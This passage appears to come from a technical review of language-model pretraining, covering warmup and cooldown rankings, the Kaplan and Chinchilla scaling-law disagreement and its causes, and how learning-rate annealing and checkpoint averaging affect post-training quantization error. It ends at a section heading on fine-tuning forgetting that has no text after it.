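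| Cooldown starts at step | Pairs that kept their order | Peak rates with the same best warmup | Largest loss from trusting the earlier ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 19 of 20 | 6 of 6 | 0.0000 |
| 16,000 | 27 of 31 | 3 of 6 | 0.0047 |
| 32,000 | 50 of 56 | 4 of 6 | 0.0088 |
| 64,000 | 49 of 56 | 4 of 6 | 0.0028 |
| 128,000 | 57 of 60 | 5 of 6 | 0.0001 |

Overall, 202 of 223 pairs (91%) kept their order, and the best warmup length stayed the same in 22 of 30 cases. When it changed, keeping the original choice usually raised the loss only slightly. For comparison, a fixed warmup of 1,000 steps in the paper's main experiments gave a loss about 0.014 higher on average than the best choice. Some of the changes in order may be due to chance, since each setting has only one random seed and several warmup lengths were often nearly tied.

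In the exceptions, the winner changed to a longer warmup, mostly at the higher peak learning rates. Topollai and Choromanska offer two explanations for why a long warmup can help, and this pattern is relevant to both.

The first uses a fixed quadratic without noise. It predicts that runs with a short warmup end up ahead after a final decay, but in the experiment they ended up behind. At a peak rate close to the stability limit, the factor 1 − ηh is close to −1, so the weight jumps from side to side and its error hardly shrinks. A long warmup spends more steps at lower rates, where that error disappears, but it makes slower progress in flat directions. The final decay passes through the same low rates in every run, so it should remove the error from all of them and leave only the long warmup's slower progress.

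The other account adds batch noise, which makes large steps move error from steep directions into flat ones, and a long warmup reduces this transfer. A short cooldown barely changes the error in flat directions, so this benefit would remain while the long warmup's temporary disadvantages in steep directions faded. That fits the observed shift, and it suggests more generally that advantages last when they lie in directions too flat for the cooldown to change much.

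The agreement in the table comes from nearly ideal conditions, since the candidates in each comparison had the same model, data, optimizer and learning rate, and differed only in how training had begun. A ranking of peak learning rates made before cooldown is much less reliable, because the part of the loss that cooldown removes grows with the learning rate. Comparisons of optimizers on one schedule, as in *ZEMA*, fall in between, because the optimizers may differ in how much noise their updates have.

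A stable ranking by loss also doesn't guarantee a stable ranking by other measures. In Qi and colleagues' results, the ranking by mathematics score differed between unannealed checkpoints and finished models. Where the order matters, one precaution is to cool down the top two or three candidates instead of only the winner. After 128,000 steps of training, a 5,000-step cooldown adds about 4% to each candidate's training compute.

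## Scaling laws fitted to unfinished cosine runs

The first well-known dispute over unannealed checkpoints was about how large a language model should be. In 2020, researchers mostly at OpenAI concluded that developers should use most of any extra computing power to train bigger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers concluded that developers should split it equally between model size and data, and attributed the earlier result partly to losses measured partway through a cosine decay. Later experiments support the 2022 recommendation but indicate that most of the disagreement had other causes.

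### From a loss formula to a model size

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. Researchers fit it to many small training runs and use it to plan a large one. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite model and from finite data.

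Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total computation is C ≈ 6ND. With C fixed, a larger model means fewer tokens. Minimising the loss under that constraint gives

N* ∝ C^a and D* ∝ C^(1−a), with a = β/(α + β)

The dispute is about the exponent a. If a is 0.73, a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much data. If a is 0.5, both should grow by a factor of 3.2. The gap widens as computation increases. With 10,000 times the computation, an exponent of 0.73 gives a model about eight times larger than an exponent of 0.5 does.

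### One schedule for every run

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings (the weights that turn tokens into vectors). Nearly all the runs used a 3,000-step warmup followed by a cosine decay to zero at step 250,000. At 524,288 tokens per step, the full schedule covers 131 billion tokens, or almost six passes through their dataset.

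"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" fitted the loss as a function of model size and training time, using every step after warmup. It concluded that the best use of a fixed compute budget is to train a very large model and stop well before it converges, when the loss is about 10% above its converged value. The optimal model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, after a correction for batch size. The advice to stop early therefore rested on losses from early in the cosine schedule, when the learning rate was still high.

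In Appendix D.6, Kaplan and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model with many different decay shapes and concluded that "the choice of learning rate schedule is mostly irrelevant", as long as the learning rates add up to a large enough total and the schedule includes a warmup and a final decay to almost zero. Loss varied by about 0.05 between random seeds, so the test could not detect small effects.

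This test compared final losses from complete runs, whereas the scaling law used losses from partway through them. Two schedules can reach the same final loss but have different losses halfway through, as warmup-stable-decay and cosine do. According to the caption to the schedule experiment, decaying all the way to zero also tends to give "a fixed improvement" near the end. If that improvement were the same for every model size and run length, leaving it out would not change the recommended model size. Kaplan and colleagues did not check this, and they listed as a caveat that short runs might work better with a higher learning rate, which they had not tried.

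### The objection from Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, argued that a checkpoint taken far before the end of a 131-billion-token cosine schedule has a higher loss than a model whose schedule ended at that point. Using the checkpoint's loss therefore underestimates how well a model can perform when trained on less data. They thought this contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

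"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested how the length of the cosine schedule affects final loss. For each of two training lengths, it held the number of steps fixed and set the cosine to last 1, 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 or 5 times as long as the run. The final loss was clearly worse when the cosine was more than 25% longer than the run.

Their own scaling study covered more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and they estimated the exponent in three ways:

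| Method | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Lowest loss at each budget, anywhere along the training curves | 0.50 |
| Final losses of models trained with equal computation | 0.49 |
| Loss formula fitted to all final losses | 0.46 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, for comparison | 0.73 |

The analysis in the top row did allow intermediate losses. Hoffmann and colleagues trained each model size with four cosine schedules whose lengths spanned a factor of 16, then took the run with the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Every point they selected came from the last 15% of its run, so a nearly finished short run always had a lower loss than a longer run whose learning rate was still high.

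They also compared the two recommendations directly at 10²¹ operations, where a 2.8-billion-parameter model finished with a lower loss than one with 4.74 billion parameters, the size given by Kaplan's law. At much larger scale, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and Gopher scored 60.0%. The common rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from this work.

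These comparisons are good evidence that the new recommendation was better, but much weaker evidence about why the old one was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a cosine schedule longer than the training run raises the loss, but they never refitted the scaling law with such schedules to see whether the exponent changed.

### How an overstated loss moves the optimum

The direction of the effect is easy to get wrong, so a worked example helps. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate that fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* but could not recover the published law, so the constants are only illustrative here.

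Let the formula give the true loss of an annealed model. Suppose that a checkpoint from a 131-billion-token cosine has an extra loss proportional to its current learning rate, as in the one-weight model, and that the extra loss is 0.10 at the peak for every model. Ignore warmup. The best model at three budgets is then:

| Computation | Best model, all runs annealed | Best model, judged by checkpoints of the long cosine |
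|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10¹⁸ | 181M parameters, 5.5B tokens | 180M parameters, 5.6B tokens |
| 6 × 10²⁰ | 1.45B parameters, 69B tokens | 0.83B parameters, 120B tokens |
| 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2.4B parameters, 131B tokens | 2.4B parameters, 131B tokens |

At the middle budget, the 1.45B model would reach a loss of 2.381 and the 0.83B model 2.391 if each model's schedule finished at its own token count. The larger model's checkpoint, at 69 billion tokens, is only halfway through the cosine, which adds 0.046 to its loss. The smaller model's checkpoint, at 120 billion tokens, has only 0.002 of extra loss. The measured losses are therefore 2.427 for the larger model and 2.393 for the smaller one, which reverses their order because the true difference is only 0.010.

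At any single budget, the overstatement therefore makes *smaller* models look better, because they train on more tokens and get further down the cosine. The bias towards larger models comes from comparing budgets. Between the middle and bottom rows, the apparent best size rises from 0.83 to 2.4 billion parameters while compute grows 3.2-fold, which implies an exponent of 0.93, compared with a true exponent of 0.45 in this example. A developer who extrapolated from those two points would build a model that is far too large.

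The apparent exponent depends on which part of the cosine the data come from. Between the top and middle rows it is 0.33, which is wrong in the other direction. If all the budgets were near or below the top row's, the exponent would be almost exactly right, because the cosine has barely begun to fall there and every checkpoint has nearly the same extra loss of 0.10.

### What accounted for the disagreement

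Kaplan and colleagues' data appear to have come mostly from the flat early part of the cosine schedule. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the 2020 setup with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and a similar range of compute budgets. In that reproduction, the optimal training length never exceeded 10 billion tokens, by which point the 131-billion-token cosine has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%.

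They then corrected one feature at a time and refitted the exponent, on two datasets:

| Setup | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Computation in the last layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Cosine matched to each run as well | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Constant rate after warmup, optimizer settings tuned for each model size | 0.497 | 0.518 |

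(The starting values are well above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' uncorrected exponent was 0.88. The published 0.73 includes their batch-size correction.)

The largest single cause was that Kaplan and colleagues left the unembedding matrix out of their count of operations. This matrix accounts for a small share of the operations in a large model, but in the smallest of Porian's models it holds 94% of the parameters used in computation. The count therefore greatly understated the compute that small models used, which made the optimal model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does. Correcting this accounts for 38% of the exponent's total fall from 0.835 to 0.497 on RefinedWeb, and for nearly half of the corresponding fall on OpenWebText2.

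Warmup accounts for another 31% on RefinedWeb. A fixed warmup of 3,000 steps lasts 1.57 billion tokens, at least as long as the whole optimal run for some small models. These models needed extra tokens to finish warmup, so at small budgets the best model looked smaller than it should have. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting the number of warmup tokens equal to the model's parameter count.

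The remaining 31% came from the optimizer settings. With half a million tokens per batch, a small compute-optimal model gets only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one of AdamW's averaging constants for each model size. With a constant learning rate, they got an exponent of 0.497, almost exactly Hoffmann's.

Matching the cosine to each run lowered the exponent by only about 0.03, or 9% of the total fall on RefinedWeb, and the final setup reached 0.497 without any decay. This is strong evidence that the result doesn't require careful decay at these scales. However, the percentages depend on the order of the corrections, and Porian and colleagues used only one order. Their main results also cover untuned settings with and without decay, and tuned settings without decay, but not tuned settings with decay. If decay lowered the exponent by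 another 0.03 with tuned settings, the close match with 0.5 would be partly luck.

The learning-rate schedule still accounts for part of the discrepancy, because it includes warmup. Porian and colleagues acknowledge that Hoffmann's hypothesis could be read as covering the whole schedule, but they take it to be about decay, since the test of cosine lengths kept warmup fixed. On either reading, nearly a third of the discrepancy on RefinedWeb came from warmup, when the learning rate was still rising and was wrong for that stage of the run.

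The main reservation about these fits is their small scale, since their largest budget was about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/20,000 of Chinchilla's. In the worked example, a long cosine distorts the exponent only when the best runs reach the steep middle of the schedule, and the best runs in these fits never did. A study that used losses from 30% to 80% of the way through its runs could still make the error Hoffmann and colleagues described.

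A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still repeats their explanation, attributing Kaplan's result to early training dynamics in unfinished runs without mentioning warmup or the last layer. Readers of scaling studies often can't check such claims. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 scaling papers and found that only 17 provided checkpoints or the measured scores.

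### A shared offset and one that depends on size

Porian and colleagues also found that decay lowered the loss substantially, and by more at larger compute budgets. This is consistent with their finding that decay hardly affects the exponent, because the best model size at a given budget depends only on differences in loss between models at that budget.

Close to the optimum, the loss at a fixed budget is roughly a parabola in u = ln N, with its minimum at u* and curvature κ:

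L(u) ≈ L* + ½ · κ · (u − u*)²

Suppose unannealed checkpoints overstate this loss by p + s · (u − u*), where p is the same for every model at that budget and s measures how fast the overstatement grows with model size. Setting the derivative to zero puts the apparent minimum at

u = u* − s/κ

The shared part p drops out, so the recommended sizes stay the same even if p is large and grows from one budget to the next. But p changes the predicted loss, so a developer who wants to know how good a model will be still needs annealed runs.

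The size-dependent part s moves the minimum, and it takes very little. With Hoffmann's constants, κ is 0.133 at 6 × 10¹⁸ operations and 0.066 at 6 × 10²⁰. If each doubling of model size added just 0.01 to the overstatement, the recommended model would be 10% too small at the lower budget and 20% too small at the higher one. The exponent would drop from 0.45 to 0.43. (If s/κ were the same at every budget, all the sizes would be wrong by the same factor and the exponent would survive.)

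Porian's shift of 0.03 suggests that the offset in their runs was close to uniform across model sizes, though perhaps not exactly, since the 95% intervals with and without decay only just touch on RefinedWeb. We can't assume the offset is uniform in other runs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), annealing raised the exponent from 0.574 to 0.686, a shift towards larger models.

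The same reasoning applies to any property that researchers compare across model sizes at unannealed checkpoints. The schedule does not distort a trend with size if annealing would change every model by the same amount, but researchers can check this only by annealing models of more than one size.

### Why intermediate checkpoints can improve a prediction

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, seem to contradict Hoffmann's warning more directly. They collected losses from 485 published models, including Pythia, and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws. In each model family, they set aside the largest model and predicted its loss from the smaller ones. Laws fitted to losses from throughout training predicted that loss much more accurately than laws fitted only to losses from the ends of runs.

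They do recommend dropping the earliest checkpoints. For Pythia and for OPT, a family of models from Meta, the error was above 15% with all checkpoints included and fell to between 4% and 10% without those from the first 10 billion tokens.

More data points help because individual runs are noisy. A model family may have only five or six sizes, and one unlucky run can distort the fit of a five-parameter formula. Using whole training curves gives the fit hundreds of points, and a small bias in each may cause less error than noise does when there are only a few points.

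The design of the test also hides most of the bias. Choshen and colleagues scored predictions on all of the large model's checkpoints after the first 30% of training, not only on its final loss. In Pythia, the learning rate over those checkpoints falls from 82% of its peak to 10%, the same range as in the smaller models used to fit the law. If annealing lowers the loss by a similar amount at every size, a law fitted to unannealed checkpoints will predict other unannealed checkpoints very well. The test does not show whether the law would predict the loss of a model that had finished its schedule at the same number of tokens.

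They regard a relative error of about 4% as the best that scaling laws typically achieve. For a loss of 2.5, that is an error of 0.10, as large as the entire annealing effect in the worked example. A bias of that size would be hard to see in their results, but it is ten times the true difference between the example's two models at the middle budget. Intermediate checkpoints can therefore be accurate enough for forecasting a loss but too biased for choosing a model size.

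Choshen and colleagues acknowledge that their formula treats the effect of the schedule as negligible, and suggest that later work should account for it. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) does so by using both the learning rate at each step and the number of steps as inputs. This lets researchers use the whole training curve without treating a checkpoint at a high learning rate as a finished model.

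### One long cosine against many shorter ones

The most direct recent measurement of the bias comes from Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) at Harvard's Kempner Institute. In *Anytime Pretraining*, they trained a 150-million-parameter model with separately tuned cosine schedules that ended at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times the compute-optimal number of tokens. The line through the six final losses, which they call the cosine envelope, shows how good a cosine-trained model can be at each training length. They did the same for a 300-million-parameter model up to 16 times the compute-optimal amount.

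Meterez and colleagues then measured the loss at intermediate checkpoints under the schedule tuned for the longest run. The loss was well above the envelope and met it only near the end of the run, and they describe these checkpoints as "substantially suboptimal". Hoffmann's premise therefore holds in runs many times longer than compute-optimal, which are now common.

But unfinished decay explains only part of the gap. Meterez and colleagues tuned each cosine for its own length, so a short run may also have had a better peak learning rate than the long run. A cooldown branched from the long run would isolate the effect of decay by keeping the peak the same. The gap is best read as the total penalty for using a long run's checkpoint in place of a well-tuned short run.

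The experiment also gives no new reason to doubt Porian and colleagues' finding. It varies the amount of data at a fixed model size, while the exponent depends on how the gap differs between model sizes at a fixed compute budget. It includes only two sizes, each with its own range of training lengths, which is too few to establish that difference.

Meterez and colleagues mainly wanted a schedule that would give good checkpoints at any point in training. They tested a constant learning rate and one that falls roughly as 1/√t, and evaluated a running average of the weights instead of the latest weights. The averaging window grew in proportion to the training so far. In both cases, a single run stayed close to the cosine envelope at nearly every length. When they chose the settings at four times the compute-optimal amount and kept them fixed, the run still tracked the envelope to the end, with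 a gap only at the shortest length.

Averaging can replace a cooldown because it cancels much of the scatter across the valley, as it did with Dremov and colleagues' nine models. The theory behind the paper also implies that decay should help less when batches are large, because there is less noise to remove. Hägele and colleagues had earlier found that averaging over a fixed window helped but did not fully match a cooldown, so the growing window may be important.

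Measuring the loss at many points along a run takes much less compute with averaging than with a cooldown branch at each point, because averaging needs only an extra copy of the weights and no further training. Meterez and colleagues compared the schedules only on validation loss, so their results do not show whether an averaged checkpoint also resembles an annealed one in its abilities or internal representations.

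## Quantization error along training runs

Language models seem to become harder to quantize the longer they train. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (Ouyang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) and *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) both attribute this to more training data. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) attributes most of it to the learning-rate schedule. Its experiments decayed the learning rate from several points in a single run and compared the results with the undecayed run. This is closer to a clean two-by-two comparison of training length and learning-rate decay than the evidence in any other dispute about checkpoints.

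### What rounding does to the loss

Developers usually train a language model with 16 or 32 bits per weight and afterwards often store the weights with 8, 4 or fewer bits. This step, post-training quantization, saves memory. It also speeds up text generation, because the chip spends much of that time reading weights from memory.

In the simplest method, the weights in a group share a step size s, and each weight moves to the nearest multiple of s:

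w → s · round(w/s)

With b bits, the multiples run from −2^(b−1) to 2^(b−1) − 1, and the step s must be large enough for the largest weight to fit. If the largest weight in a group is 0.07, the step at 4 bits is 0.01, and a weight of 0.034 rounds to 0.03. At 3 bits the step is 0.023, and the same weight rounds to 0.023. At 2 bits the step is 0.07, and the weight rounds to zero. GPTQ, the method behind most of the results below, rounds a few weights at a time and adjusts the remaining ones so that each layer's output on sample text changes as little as possible.

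The damage depends on curvature as well as step size. If the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, each has mean zero and variance s²/12. Near a minimum, the loss is roughly quadratic, and averaging over the errors gives

expected rise in loss ≈ (s²/24) · tr(H)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The formula is only a guide because GPTQ's errors are not independent. It predicts that going from 4 bits to 3 makes the step 7/3 times as large and multiplies the damage by 5.4. The constants fitted by Kumar and colleagues give about the same factor per bit.

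Ouyang and Kumar both report the loss after rounding minus the loss before. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues use a relative measure:

relative error = (loss after rounding / loss before rounding) − 1

If rounding raises the loss from 2.50 to 2.60, the relative error is 4%. Annealing lowers the loss before rounding, which is the denominator, so the relative error rises slightly even if rounding adds the same amount of loss. This effect is small, since an increase of 0.10 on a loss of 2.60 is 3.8%. A sharp jump in the relative error must therefore come from an increase in the loss that rounding adds.

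### The evidence for data

Ouyang and colleagues quantized 20 checkpoints from each of six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, to 2, 3 and 4 bits. They stopped at step 98,000, after about 206 billion tokens, because the training text probably repeats from there on. The rise in loss fitted

rise ≈ 0.017 · D^0.525 / (N^0.226 · P^5.50)

where D is the number of tokens, N the number of parameters outside the embeddings and P the number of bits. Ten times as much data multiplies the damage by 3.4. They projected this law to 100 trillion tokens, nearly 500 times beyond their last checkpoint, and predicted severe damage at 2 and 3 bits. They also proposed using the damage as a gauge of how fully trained a model is.

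None of these checkpoints was annealed. Under Pythia's schedule, the learning rate was still 31% of its peak at step 98,000. Rounding the 12B model to 3 bits did little harm until about 100 billion tokens, then began to degrade it. The learning rate was then at 78% of its peak and starting to fall quickly, so either the data or the schedule could be responsible.

Seven of the 20 Pythia checkpoints lie between steps 2,000 and 14,000, in the flat early part of the cosine schedule. Quantization damage began much earlier in the smaller models than in the 12B model, and learning-rate decay can't explain any rise during those steps.

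Ouyang and colleagues saw that weights change a lot between neighbouring early checkpoints and hardly at all between late ones. They argued that a model whose weights fluctuate as much as they do early in training is robust to small changes, including rounding. But the learning rate largely determines how much the weights fluctuate, so this explanation also depends on the learning rate.

Kumar and colleagues avoided unfinished schedules by training separate models of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, each with its own complete cosine schedule, and quantizing the final weights. The increase in loss from quantization still grew with data, with an exponent of 0.51, close to the 0.53 from Pythia. Two other quantization methods gave the same pattern. As training data grows, each additional token lowers the loss before quantization by less, while the increase from quantization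 keeps growing, so at some point further training makes the quantized model worse. Their smallest model reached that point at low precision.

This is better evidence than the Pythia checkpoints, but it has a subtler confound. A cosine decay fills the whole run after warmup, so the run on 26 billion tokens spent about 17 times as many steps at low learning rates as the run on 1.5 billion. If training at a low rate makes weights fragile, longer runs will end up more fragile even if the extra data has no effect. Kumar and colleagues repeated the 30M runs with a linear decay and the trend persisted, but that decay also filled the whole run after warmup, so it grew with the data in the same way.

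### Trillions of tokens at a constant rate

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantized hundreds of checkpoints from six families of public models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The clearest case is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. Its error from 4-bit quantization rose quickly at the start of training, then stayed roughly flat until about 10 trillion tokens. When the learning rate began to fall, the error jumped far above any earlier value, while the unquantized model's loss dropped.

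The law fitted to Pythia predicts that the damage from quantization will more than triple between 1 and 10 trillion tokens. SmolLM3's flat curve is strong evidence against extrapolating the law to models at a constant learning rate. 3-bit rounding also lowered average accuracy on 12 benchmarks more once the learning rate fell, though this pattern was noisier.

The four OLMo 2 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, were trained with a cosine learning-rate decay for 4 to 6 trillion tokens and then a short, steep linear decay. Their 3-bit error rose slowly during the cosine decay and sharply during the linear decay. A 1.3-billion-parameter model from the OpenSci project showed a similar jump. The 4-bit error of Amber, a 7B model, rose after a brief loss spike, although the unquantized model recovered. Apertus had large, erratic errors from the beginning. In both families, the error still increased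 as the learning rate fell.

OLMo 2's developers switched to higher-quality text for the linear decay, so the jump there could have come from the decay or the new data. SmolLM3's results after pretraining suggest that the kind of training matters too. Extending the model's context length lowered the 3-bit quantization error, reasoning training raised it a lot, and fine-tuning lowered it again. Public runs reach model sizes and token counts that controlled experiments can't, but several things usually change at once.

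### One run cooled at several ages

For a controlled test, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with the Pythia architecture on up to 100 billion tokens from a single web dataset. They held the learning rate at 0.003 and ran extra cooldowns to zero at about 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens. (The paper gives the length of the cooldown as both 1,900 steps and 10% of a run of 190,000 steps, so the exact length is unclear.)

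The 4-bit error jumped in every cooldown and ended at a comparable level each time, although the last model had seen about eight times as much data as the first. With 12 billion tokens as "early" and 100 billion as "late", the results fill all four cells:

| Comparison | What differs | 4-bit error |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | Annealing, early in the data | Jumps |
| C to D | Annealing, late in the data | Jumps |
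| A to C | Data, both models unannealed | Rises slightly |
| B to D | Data, both models annealed | About the same |

Someone who had only A and D would see a large increase in quantization error and could easily attribute it to the data, when nearly all of it came from annealing. The new text used during a cooldown can't explain the increase, because the main run trained on the same kind of text at a constant learning rate and its error barely changed. The model cooled at 12 billion tokens would score as about as fully trained as the one cooled at 100 billion on the measure proposed by Ouyang and colleagues.

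Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues repeated Kumar's experiment with models of 70 and 160 million parameters. Under cosine schedules, the damage from quantization grew with the number of tokens, as Kumar had found. Under warmup-stable-decay, it grew more slowly in the 70M model and not at all in the 160M model. The number of tokens alone therefore can't explain the growth under cosine, though the remaining growth at 70M suggests that it still matters when a model is small relative to its training data.

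The length of the decay is a plausible cause of the rest. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 60-million-parameter models on a fixed budget of 192 billion tokens with warmup-stable-decay, varying the share of the run spent in decay. A 20% decay gave the lowest loss before rounding, but a 10% decay gave a lower loss after rounding to 4 bits. Both decays ended at the same learning rate, so the final learning rate alone does not determine how much rounding raises a model's loss.

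Higher peak learning rates also gave smaller quantization errors when Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained the 160M model at several peak rates and lowered all of them to zero. Peaks of 0.001 and 0.003 led to similar losses before rounding, but the model with the higher peak degraded less when rounded. They found the same pattern in a 7B model trained at four rates for 250 billion tokens, with the rate then decayed over another 50 billion. In the 160M model, the error of cosine runs varied with run length, but changing the peak rate had a larger effect and sometimes improved both the error and the loss. Stronger weight decay also reduced the error among models with similar loss, though by less than a higher learning rate did.

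### Curvature in every direction

The rounding formula implies that damage should follow the sum of the curvatures. To check this, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues estimated that sum, which is the trace of the Hessian H, along the 160M run. The full H for this model would have about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ entries, but a computer can calculate the product Hz for a vector z without storing H. If the entries of z are each randomly +1 or −1, then zᵀHz equals the trace on average.

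The trace stayed flat at the constant rate and rose abruptly in every cooldown, much like the quantization error. Sharpness in the steepest direction tracked the error less closely, since it also rose temporarily early in the constant phase. Of the 25 largest curvatures, only the largest grew in the constant phase, while all 25 grew in the cooldowns. Rounding disturbs weights in every direction, so one steep direction among millions should have little effect on the error.

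Two further results help rule out other explanations. In models trained at lower peak learning rates, rounding moved the weights a shorter distance but raised the loss more, so the extra damage did not come from larger rounding errors. A modified AdamW changed the size of the weights and prevented most of the usual gradient growth near the end of training, but the quantization error stayed almost the same.

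So far, this evidence shows only a correlation between curvature and damage. Watts and colleagues came closer to testing the cause with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way uphill, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights around which the loss stays low. They trained a 60-million-parameter model with AdamW at a constant learning rate and switched to SAM only for the decay. Quantizing this model to 4 bits did less damage than quantizing one trained entirely with AdamW, especially in the longest runs. They also annealed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model over its final 50 billion tokens with each optimizer. The SAM version lost 40% less benchmark performance than the AdamW version when rounded to 4 bits.

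Both optimizers used the same data and learning-rate schedule, so a falling learning rate does not necessarily cause this much damage. The damage depends on how curved the surrounding loss surface becomes as the rate falls.

### Averaging is not annealing

Meterez and colleagues found that a running average of the weights, without learning-rate decay, could bring the loss close to that of a finished cosine run. An averaged checkpoint might therefore seem a low-compute replacement for an annealed one.

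Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues compared checkpoint averaging with learning-rate cooldown by averaging the last five checkpoints of their constant-rate 160M run, saved 500 steps apart. Before rounding, the average had a lower loss than the latest checkpoint but a higher loss than the cooldown branches. After rounding to 3 bits, it matched or beat every cooldown branch.

That result would be impossible in the model with one weight and a fixed curvature, because averaging and annealing both bring the weight towards the bottom of the same curve, where rounding does the same damage however the weight got there. In the real network, annealing evidently leads to a more sharply curved region and averaging does not. An averaged checkpoint may therefore respond differently to changes in its weights than an annealed one with the same loss. A researcher who needs cell B and has no compute for a cooldown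 can use averaging to estimate the loss, but would have to validate averaging separately for any other property.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, extended the comparison to models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. They divide the error of an average into lag, because old checkpoints miss recent progress, and noise, the random scatter that remains. If the checkpoint saved d intervals ago gets weight w_d, and the weights add up to 1, then

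lag = Σ d · w_d and remaining noise variance = Σ w_d²

with the second quantity expressed as a share of one checkpoint's variance. An equal average of ten checkpoints has a lag of 4.5 intervals and keeps 10% of the variance. Giving newer checkpoints linearly more weight cuts the lag to 3 intervals but keeps 12.7%. (The calculation assumes that the scatter of one saved checkpoint is unrelated to that of the next.)

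In a 125-million-parameter model, the linear average did better at 4 bits and the equal average did better at 2 bits, which fits the theory that coarse rounding makes leftover noise more harmful. Wang and colleagues compared averaging with two learning-rate decay schedules in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Averaging gave lower perplexity over 2, 3 and 4 bits combined, with the largest advantage at 2 bits.

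Averaging can also help after annealing, but the benefit varies. Each of the three larger OLMo 2 models is an average of several models that went through the linear decay separately, and each had a smaller 3-bit error than any of its components. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports only modest gains from averaging the last few checkpoints of a single annealing phase in a 0.5B model. Averaging shrank the loss gap by up to 10% with simple rounding and up to 2% with GPTQ, and made no discernible difference when the quantized model was also trained to imitate the original. The gains may be small because checkpoints from the same decay lie close together and are already in the more curved region, so averaging has less to cancel.

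### Where data may still matter

The paper by Watts and colleagues is the closest to a reply from the original authors, since it shares an author, Aditi Raghunathan, with Kumar's paper. Its results support the view that the schedule matters, but they also show that the amount of data matters too. In 60M-parameter models trained on 12 to 192 billion tokens, each with a complete schedule, 4-bit rounding did much more damage at the largest token budgets. Models trained with a constant learning rate and a 10% decay were also most sensitive at those budgets. These findings conflict with the nearly equal errors of Catalan-Tatjer's cooled models. Watts and colleagues cite that work on annealing but don't discuss the conflict.

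The experiments differ in several ways that could explain it:

| Experiment | Tokens per parameter | Peak learning rate | Error as data grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, 30M, cosine | 50 to 870 | 0.0006 | Grows |
| Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, 160M, cooldown branches | 75 to 625 | 0.003 | About the same |
| Watts and colleagues, 60M, complete schedules | 200 to 3,200 | About 0.0003 | Grows |
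| SmolLM3, 3B, constant phase only | Up to about 3,300 | 0.0002 | Flat after an early rise |

Watts and colleagues trained on up to five times as many tokens per parameter as Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, with a peak learning rate about ten times lower. Both papers found that a lower peak makes models more fragile, so the higher rate in Catalan-Tatjer's 160M runs may have hidden an effect of data. Watts's runs also spent a fixed share of training on decay, so the decay grew longer with more data even under warmup-stable-decay. Both results may be right for their own settings.

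SmolLM3 can't settle the question, although it was trained on about as many tokens per parameter as the longest of Watts's runs. Its constant-rate checkpoints provide cells A and C, and its final model provides D, but B is missing because nobody annealed it early. B is needed because extra data could make the jump in error during annealing larger even if it has no effect on the error at a constant rate. A direct test would branch from SmolLM3's checkpoints at 1 and 10 trillion tokens, lower the learning rate over the same number of steps and on the same text, and compare the two errors after rounding.

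## Forgetting when later checkpoints are fine-tuned

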